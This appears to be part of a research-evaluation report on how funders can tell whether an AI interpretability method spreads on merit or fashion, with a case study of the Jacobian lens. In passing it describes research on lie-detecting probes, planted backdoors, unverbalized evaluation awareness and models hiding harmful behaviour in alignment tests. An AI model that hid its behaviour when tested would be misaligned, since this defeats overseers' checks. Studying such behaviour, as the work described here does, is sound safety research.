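5. Ask a colleague who knows the field to code ten of the papers independently. If the two sets of codes often differ, use broader groups. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025), a study of how scientists use large AI models, settled on just three: background, uses and extends.

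Written rules help with borderline cases. *How Do We Engage with Other Disciplines?* (2026) doesn't count a remark that many studies have adopted an approach as evidence for a claim, because the remark only describes the literature. By the same rule, such a remark about an alignment method is a mention. *EchoReview* (2026), a system that learns to write peer reviews from citations, supplies useful questions, such as whether the citing paper reuses the core method, improves on it, or reports that it generalises poorly.

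Here is an invented result for a new kind of probe that is supposed to detect lying and has 600 citing papers.

| Code | What the citing paper does | Example | Papers out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention | Names the method in passing | Lists the probe among recent monitoring tools | 24 |
| Motivation | Takes its own question from the method's results | Asks why models represent lies so clearly | 9 |
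| Use | Runs the method to learn about something else | Searches customer service transcripts for lies | 3 |
| Comparison | Tests the method against others | Sets the probe against simply asking the model | 1 |
| Modification | Changes the method | Trains the probe with fewer labelled examples | 2 |
| Challenge | Gives a reason to think the method doesn't work as its authors claimed | Argues that the probe may be detecting the topic of a conversation | 1 |

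Six of the 40 papers ran the probe (the three uses, the comparison and the two modifications), which is 15%. A standard way to calculate the uncertainty is the Wilson interval,

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the share in the sample, n is the sample size and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.15 and n = 40, it runs from about 7% to 29%. So the number of papers that ran the probe could be anywhere from about 42 to 174 of the 600. If the evaluator coded 160 papers and found the same share, the interval would shrink to between 10% and 21%.

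Forty papers are enough to distinguish a method that most citing papers run from one that hardly any run, but too few for finer comparisons. If 12 of 40 papers (30%) had run a rival method, the difference from 15% could easily be chance.

A random sample is also likely to miss rare but important papers. If one of the 600 contains a decisive refutation, as Farquhar and colleagues' paper did for contrast-consistent search, a sample of 40 has a one in fifteen chance of including it. The evaluator should also search the whole list for words such as "fails", "baseline" and "limitations".

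### Telling fashion from merit in the sample

Citations coded as "use" are the most encouraging sign that a method spread on merit. Someone who runs a probe to find lies in customer service transcripts has little reason to care about the probe's reputation. If the probe didn't work, they would probably notice and try something else. The method also probably spread on merit if outside teams have compared it with a strong baseline and it usually did better, or if people kept using it after a serious challenge.

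Fashion is more likely if a method has been around for years and nearly all its citations are still mentions and motivations. Another warning sign is a paper that justifies its choice of method only by the method's popularity. Mentions made up 60% of citations in Liu's human-written sentences, so some are normal. But that figure counts individual citations, and a paper that cites a method five times may mention it four times and use it once, so the share of papers that only mention a method should be somewhat lower.

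People can mention a method within days but may need months to run it and write up the results. If 90% of the papers citing a six-month-old method only mention it, the method may just be new. Classifying recent and older citing papers separately helps show how the shares change over time. A rising share of uses suggests that people who tried the method found it worthwhile. If the share of mentions rises with no new uses, that suggests authors feel they ought to cite it.

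Only six papers in the hypothetical sample ran the probe, which is too few for the number under each code to mean much. The evaluator would learn more by reading all six closely. For example, three uses by students at the laboratory that developed the probe would be much weaker evidence of merit than three by researchers with no ties to the laboratory who had first tried a simpler method.

### What the sample misses

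A useful method may get few citations. Researchers often use linear probes without citing anybody because the technique is so familiar, and engineers who build a monitor into a product may never write a paper. Some of this use can be found in public code. *The Impact of Responsible AI Research on Innovation and Development* (2024) tracked research papers into patents and code repositories, but didn't record why they were cited. An evaluator can search repositories for the method's software package and check whether the projects that depend on it are still active.

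Some of the most useful criticism appears outside papers. The two inoculation prompting teams, for example, aired their disagreement in the comments below an announcement. A list of citing papers wouldn't include that exchange, so the evaluator should also check forum posts and their comments.

Papers can also engage seriously with a method, and do careful work, within a mistaken research programme. A sample of papers citing SAEs, taken at the end of 2024, would have included new designs, larger models and detailed technical advice, but very few comparisons with simpler methods. Judged by the six codes alone, these papers would have looked like healthy uptake.

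The evaluator notes downstream tasks separately to catch this problem. If ten papers in a sample all improve a method's scores on its supporters' measures and none tries a downstream task, the evaluator doesn't know whether the method helps anyone make an AI system safer.

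## Judging a recent method with all the signals: the Jacobian lens

The field had spent more than a year on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) by the time several teams had compared them with simpler methods. Evaluators usually have to judge a method earlier, when some signals are missing and others are hard to interpret. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is at that stage now. Anthropic announced it on 6 July 2026, and by December outsiders had used it in many experiments but had not settled how much it helps with safety.

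### What the lens does

A language model's final step turns the activations of its last layer into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens, a simple tool from 2020, applies the same step to an earlier layer's activations to see which tokens score highest. It works well in layers near the end of a model but often fails in earlier ones, which may represent the same concepts differently.

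Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, designed the J-lens to correct for this difference. They ran a model on 1,000 ordinary texts and calculated how a tiny change in one layer's activations would change the last layer's, both at the same token and at every later one. Each calculation gives a Jacobian, a table of rates of change. Averaging these tables gives one matrix per layer, J, and the reading of an activation h is

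softmax(W · norm(J h)).

Here norm is the model's usual rescaling, W is its final step, and softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. If J leaves h unchanged, the formula is the logit lens. Averaging over many texts should pick out what the model is generally likely to output, rather than what one text happens to make it output. In one demonstration, Claude Sonnet 4.5 copied a sentence about an old painting after being told to concentrate on citrus fruits, and the top word in the J-lens at several layers was "orange".

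Gurnee and colleagues claim that these ready-to-say concepts, which they call the J-space, do more than prepare the model's next words. The model can also report them and use them to reason over several steps, but it mostly doesn't need them for routine work such as writing fluent text. The researchers compare this with global workspace theory, according to which people are conscious of whatever information the brain makes available to many of its processes at once. They take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

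In one experiment, the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They swapped the J-lens direction for its choice, "Soccer", with the direction for another item, "Rugby", and left the rest of the activations alone. The new item reached the model's top five answers in 88% of trials. They also built a separate representation of each concept from the model's activations when it was asked to talk about that concept, and split this representation into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part worked in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder at the same strength worked in 5%, even though the remainder accounted for about 93% of the representation's variance.

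The 88% figure is less surprising than it looks, because the method selects directions for their effect on the model's words, as the paper acknowledges. That selection less easily explains swaps that change the model's reasoning. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model read a Spanish passage, the model gave the franc instead of the peseta as the former currency but still continued the passage in Spanish.

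### Who has rebuilt it

Anthropic invited outside reviews of the paper and published them as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Neel Nanda, one of the reviewers, judges four claims separately. He accepts that models have a working memory for intermediate results and that the J-lens reads it better than the logit lens. He is "somewhat persuaded" that the J-lens is useful in practice, and gives no strong opinion on whether the memory resembles a global workspace. A funder of safety tools mainly needs to know whether the J-lens improves on the logit lens and whether it is useful in practice.

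Nanda and two researchers he mentors, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, rebuilt the lens for Qwen 3.6 27B from an advance draft. Their version showed English concepts when prompts were in other languages, and correct spellings when prompts contained typos. Swapping concepts had a weak but positive effect on what the model reported. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, perhaps because of the team's mistakes or because Qwen is a weaker model. On questions that need two facts, such as the capital of the country that makes champagne, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate step, unlike in Anthropic's experiments. Nanda suspects his questions were too easy.

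A second team, at the software company Intercom, repeated more of the work. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) ran eleven kinds of intervention on the same Qwen model and on two looped models, an unusual design that passes activations through the same layers repeatedly. All three models showed signs of a workspace, though the looped models needed different lenses and interventions. Some findings depended on how the team measured them. Two results from a simple list of the top eight tokens disappeared under a more careful method, and an apparent failure disappeared when the team removed ten directions instead of one.

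Together these results are good evidence that the basic effect isn't peculiar to Claude. They aren't fully independent, because both teams used the same Qwen model and Wang and Reid used Anthropic's fitting code. Nanda already suspected that models had a working memory, so he was hardly sceptical of this claim. But his team's disappointment with SAEs gave him reason to be careful, and he reported the failed experiments along with the successful ones.

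### Do the improved versions count as independent use?

Blank went on to improve the lens. In *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* (Blank and colleagues, 2026), her team argues that errors build up as the calculation works backwards through the model, so the J-lens is least reliable in the early layers. Its readings there are often "trash tokens" unrelated to the text. The R-lens changes the backward calculation to limit these errors. For a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens showed "Japan" at layer 2, while the J-lens didn't until layer 14. At the word "Verona", the R-lens ranked "Italy" first around layer 5, while the J-lens ranked it below 1,000th.

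The R-lens did better on all but the smallest models, and its advantage grew with size. On nearly all of them, removing the R-lens direction for an intermediate concept also damaged the model's answers more than removing the J-lens direction did. This flaw in the J-lens matters for the scientific claims too. Gurnee and colleagues reported that coherent content appears only after roughly the first third of the layers. If a repaired lens can read concepts in earlier layers, part of that boundary comes from the tool. However, *U-Space* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models, found no improvement in the early layers on its own task.

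The J++ lens, which Kola Ayonrinde and Jack Lindsey introduced in Anthropic's October 2026 *Circuits Updates*, addresses another flaw. The original method gives every position in a text equal weight, so very noisy positions corrupt the average. The J++ lens sorts activations into clusters, calculates a Jacobian for each cluster, and learns how to weight them, which mostly means discarding clusters that give poor readings. It also includes the R-lens correction. It beat both earlier lenses on Anthropic's tests, but its developers chose the weights using labelled examples in which the lens had to reveal an intermediate step. Good results on similar tests are therefore weaker evidence for the method than good results on a very different task.

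The R-lens is partly independent use, since researchers outside Anthropic found real faults and tried the method on models the original paper hadn't covered. The J++ lens adds little independent support, because it comes from Anthropic's fellowship programme and Lindsey had worked on the original. His evidence that the J-lens has flaws is still credible, because he had no reason to exaggerate them. Neither improvement shows the tool is useful for safety, just as new SAE designs did little for practical tasks.

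### Comparisons with simpler readouts

The logit lens is the obvious baseline because it needs no fitting. Gurnee and colleagues themselves found it quite useful, though less reliable in earlier layers. Nanda notes that a J-lens restricted to the current token did only slightly better than the logit lens on their tests, so most of the gain comes from including later tokens.

Four outside sources compare the two lenses. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* is a post by a self-described beginner, and *The Jacobian lens* is an anonymous online tutorial. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tested whether the activations of the language model Minerva-7B contained the right answers to questions it got wrong. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) planted backdoors in a small Qwen model and compared its weights with those of the original.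 They then used each lens to turn the differences into a ranked list of words, hoping a word naming the hidden behaviour would appear near the top.

| Test | Result for the J-lens against the logit lens |
|---|---|
| Predicting tokens in two GPT-2 models | Better at 0 of 11 layers in one and 1 of 23 in the other |
| Readings from a model with 0.8 billion parameters | Better on 6 of 6 test sets |
| Right answers behind Minerva-7B's errors | Found 25 of 29, against 21 |
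| Naming planted backdoors | Better median rank across layers in 10 of 12 settings, but rarely better when all layers were combined |

The GPT-2 result should get the least weight, even though it looks the worst for the J-lens. The test mainly scored how well each lens recovered the model's next token, but the J-lens is meant to find concepts that may never appear in the model's output. The logit lens is also known to work unusually well on GPT-2. The result still deserves some weight because the code passed sensible checks and the J-lens also did worse at predicting tokens further ahead, which it should have been good at.

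In the Minerva study, the J-lens succeeded in four cases where the other lens failed, and the reverse never happened. If the two lenses were equally good, all four cases would favor the same lens one time in eight, so this is only mild evidence that the J-lens is better. A linear probe did worse than both, finding 14 of the 29 answers within the layers the study examined and 18 at its best layer.

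The backdoor study is the most useful to an evaluator. A university team chose a downstream task that matters for safety and changed only the lens between runs. The J-lens ranked the same irrelevant words highly in many layers, which spoiled its combined results. The J++ lens beat the logit lens in all 12 settings when reading weight differences, and put a telling word in the top ten in 11 of them. Its results were mixed with a method that compares activations instead of weights. The scoring also required knowing which word to look for, which a real auditor wouldn't know.

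An auditor checking whether a model recognises a test would also have to choose which words to look for. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tested how well 22 J-lens readings predicted the behaviour of a model built for the purpose. Each reading was based on the combined probability of a group of tokens, and one of the groups came from Gurnee and colleagues. With that many readings, one may do well by chance, so an evaluator should check that the best one also works on new examples.

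### What the citing papers do with it

Outsiders began to use the J-lens almost immediately. *Silent Alarm* (2026), which appeared in July, used it to compare how different models recognise danger. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) tested whether the J-space records which concept plays which role in a sentence, and repeated one of its results with three versions of the lens.

Citations from work that uses a method are normally the most encouraging kind, but they mean less when the method takes very little effort to try. Nanda points out that in Anthropic's own tests, a lens built from ten texts was almost as good as one built from a thousand. He used 25 for his main replication, and found that a coding agent could build a lens fairly well from the paper. A reader commenting on *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, the forum version of his review, planned to train several lenses because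 they seemed an easy upgrade to the logit lens. Another replied that Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, already offered them. Convenience therefore drives much of this uptake, which makes it weaker evidence of the lens's merit, though not evidence against it.

Some uses of the lens also go beyond what anyone has shown it can do. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) looked for words such as "false" in J-lens readings to check whether a model privately rejected a claim it had been told to accept, and found no evidence that the model did. But nobody knows how often the J-lens misses a belief of this kind, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that it works mainly with single tokens and best in the middle layers. The absence of such words may therefore just mean that the lens failed, though a reading that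 reveals an unexpected concept still gives researchers something to investigate.

### The tool and the publicity

Anthropic's public announcement, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), opens by contrasting conscious and unconscious processing in the reader's own brain. This was bound to attract people with no interest in reading activations. Two of the three invited reviews also deal mainly with consciousness. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the global workspace theory of consciousness, called the finding a landmark but wanted evidence that concepts enter the J-space in an all-or-nothing way, as they do in human awareness. Anthropic added experiments in response. Researchers from Eleos AI Research, which studies the possible moral status of AI, thought the results should modestly raise the probability that language models are conscious.

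These are serious reviews of the workspace claim, but they contain little about whether the J-lens would help an auditor. Dehaene and Naccache also have a stake in the comparison, since a workspace in Claude would mean their theory applies more widely. An evaluator of the tool should give more weight to critics whose comments would be the same if the paper had never mentioned consciousness.

In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) show that the lens favours "coherent" directions, whose effects grow through the layers and stay consistent across contexts. They take no position on whether this relates to a global workspace. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) justifies the lens mathematically but calls it approximate and limited in its applications. The Hugging Face article *J-Space* discusses the lens and its interpretation separately. It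 reproduces a small example on an open model and concludes that the research doesn't establish whether Claude has subjective experiences.

One way to discount the publicity is to ask who would have tried the same code if Anthropic had released it as "an improved logit lens". People who wanted a better readout probably still would have, but much of the debate about consciousness would never have happened, so only their uptake is evidence about the tool.

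### Has it changed a safety decision?

Gurnee and colleagues used the J-lens in alignment tests, where words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared in Claude's activations but not in its answers. Removing these concepts could bring out harmful behaviour that the model had concealed. Nanda found the readings fairly persuasive but was more doubtful about the removals, which may work partly by stopping the model from saying certain words. He was more impressed by a case where the lens suggested that a model had recognised a prompt injection (instructions hidden in the material it was reading), an explanation he wouldn't have thought of himself.

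Research demonstrations like these are at the lowest levels of deployment. Nanda wanted to build a J-lens for audits of Gemini, but an intention to try a tool isn't adoption. He expected it to be moderately useful and to raise many false alarms. He also hoped to see it in the reports Anthropic publishes with new models, and those reports are the place to look for a release that the lens delayed or changed. An evaluator who hasn't searched them should give this signal a likelihood ratio of 1 rather than count it against the lens.

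### Combining signals that share a source

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a method like the J-lens starts with odds of 1 to 4, or a 20% chance, of being a real advance for safety work. Three encouraging signals then appear: a replication with a likelihood ratio of 3, an improved version with a ratio of 2, and a group of papers that use the method, also with a ratio of 2. If the signals are independent, the evaluator can multiply the ratios to get 12, which raises the odds to 12 to 4, or a 75% chance.

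Multiplying is wrong if all three depend on one laboratory's release and tools. Each ratio after the first should then measure only what the new signal adds to those already counted:

joint ratio = ratio of A × ratio of B given A × ratio of C given A and B.

If a second team using the same code has a 90% chance of success whether or not the method has merit, its success has a ratio of 1. If the third signal also has a ratio of 1, the joint ratio stays at 3, the odds become 3 to 4, and the chance that the method has merit is only 43%. If the signals are only partly dependent, the chance falls in between. For example, ratios of 3, 1.5 and 1.2 multiply to 5.4 and give a chance of 57%.

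Much of the evidence on the J-lens shares a source. The ready-made lenses in Hugging Face's *Jacobian Lens* folder come from Anthropic's library, and so do the J-lenses in the R-lens team's release, *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*. *A Bag of Concepts?* used a lens from that release. A fault in any of these could affect many papers. *Silent Dissent* (2026), a study of AI agents that give in to a majority, used Neuronpedia's lenses for Qwen and Llama. Its team found that the Gemma lens came from the base model, before its training to follow instructions, and fitted a new one for the main analysis. Other users may not have checked which version of a model their lens came from.

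The evaluator also has to decide which claim the ratios apply to. The replications are strong evidence that lenses of this kind can reveal intermediate concepts in large models, but they provide little evidence about whether an auditor catches more problems with a J-lens than with a logit lens. The backdoor study is better evidence on that question. For the claim about auditing, a joint ratio closer to 3 than to 12 seems reasonable, and much of the support is for the J++ lens rather than the original.

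### Which signals come early

Citations and quick experiments appear within weeks. A replication can come out with the original paper if the developers share a draft or, as with inoculation prompting, if two teams have the same idea. Comparisons with simple methods usually take longer. The main comparisons for SAEs took about a year and a half. The proof that undermined contrast-consistent search took a year. A record of a method's performance in deployment may take several years, especially if the method is meant to prevent rare failures.

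The J-lens has done well for its age in one respect, because several teams have already compared it with simpler tools on practical tasks, including one whose results for the original version were mixed. Hardly anyone had made such comparisons for SAEs when they were five months old.

The lack of a public case where a method changed a safety decision counts more against the method as it ages. Suppose that after five months 20% of good methods and 5% of poor ones have such a case. Finding none is then about 0.84 times as likely for a good method as for a poor one (80% divided by 95%), which lowers a 50% chance of merit only to 46%. If after three years the figures are 60% and 5%, the ratio is 0.42 and the chance falls from 50% to 30%. Even then, companies may have kept a success secret, and researchers may have ignored a good method because its authors were unknown or its code was hard to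 run.

### What happens when funders reward the signals

If grants start to depend on these signals, researchers will have a reason to produce them. In the invented example at the start of the report, 40% of good methods and 5% of the others had an outside replication, a ratio of 8. Suppose developers learn to arrange friendly replications, in which a former colleague reruns their code on an easy test, and half of the methods without a real replication get one. Even if nobody makes up any data, the shares with a replication rise to 70% and 52.5%, and the ratio falls to 1.3. A replication would then raise a 20% chance of merit to only 25%, instead of 67%.

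Deployment can also reflect fashion instead of merit. *Anthropic's J-Lens a research engineer's analysis* estimates that running the lens as a monitor takes almost no extra compute if it only looks for a small set of words. A company could therefore truthfully say that it runs the J-lens on every request, even if nobody ever acts on the results. The estimate rests partly on a small GPT-2 model and doesn't cover the quality of the readings.

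Costly signals are harder to fake if they cost more for a poor method than for a good one. Suppose a funder offers $200,000 to any team whose tool can find faults hidden in a set of models, and taking part costs $50,000 in staff time. A team with a good tool that passes 70% of the time would gain $90,000 on average, while a team with a poor tool that passes 10% of the time would lose $30,000, so developers who know their tool is poor will stay away.

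A large company might value the publicity from passing at $1 million and enter a poor tool anyway, so a rich developer's willingness to spend money is weak evidence that its tool is good. The cost may also shut out a student with a good idea, unless the funder pays it. But a good tool would still be seven times as likely to pass as a poor one, as long as the funder chooses the testers, keeps the faults secret and publishes every result.
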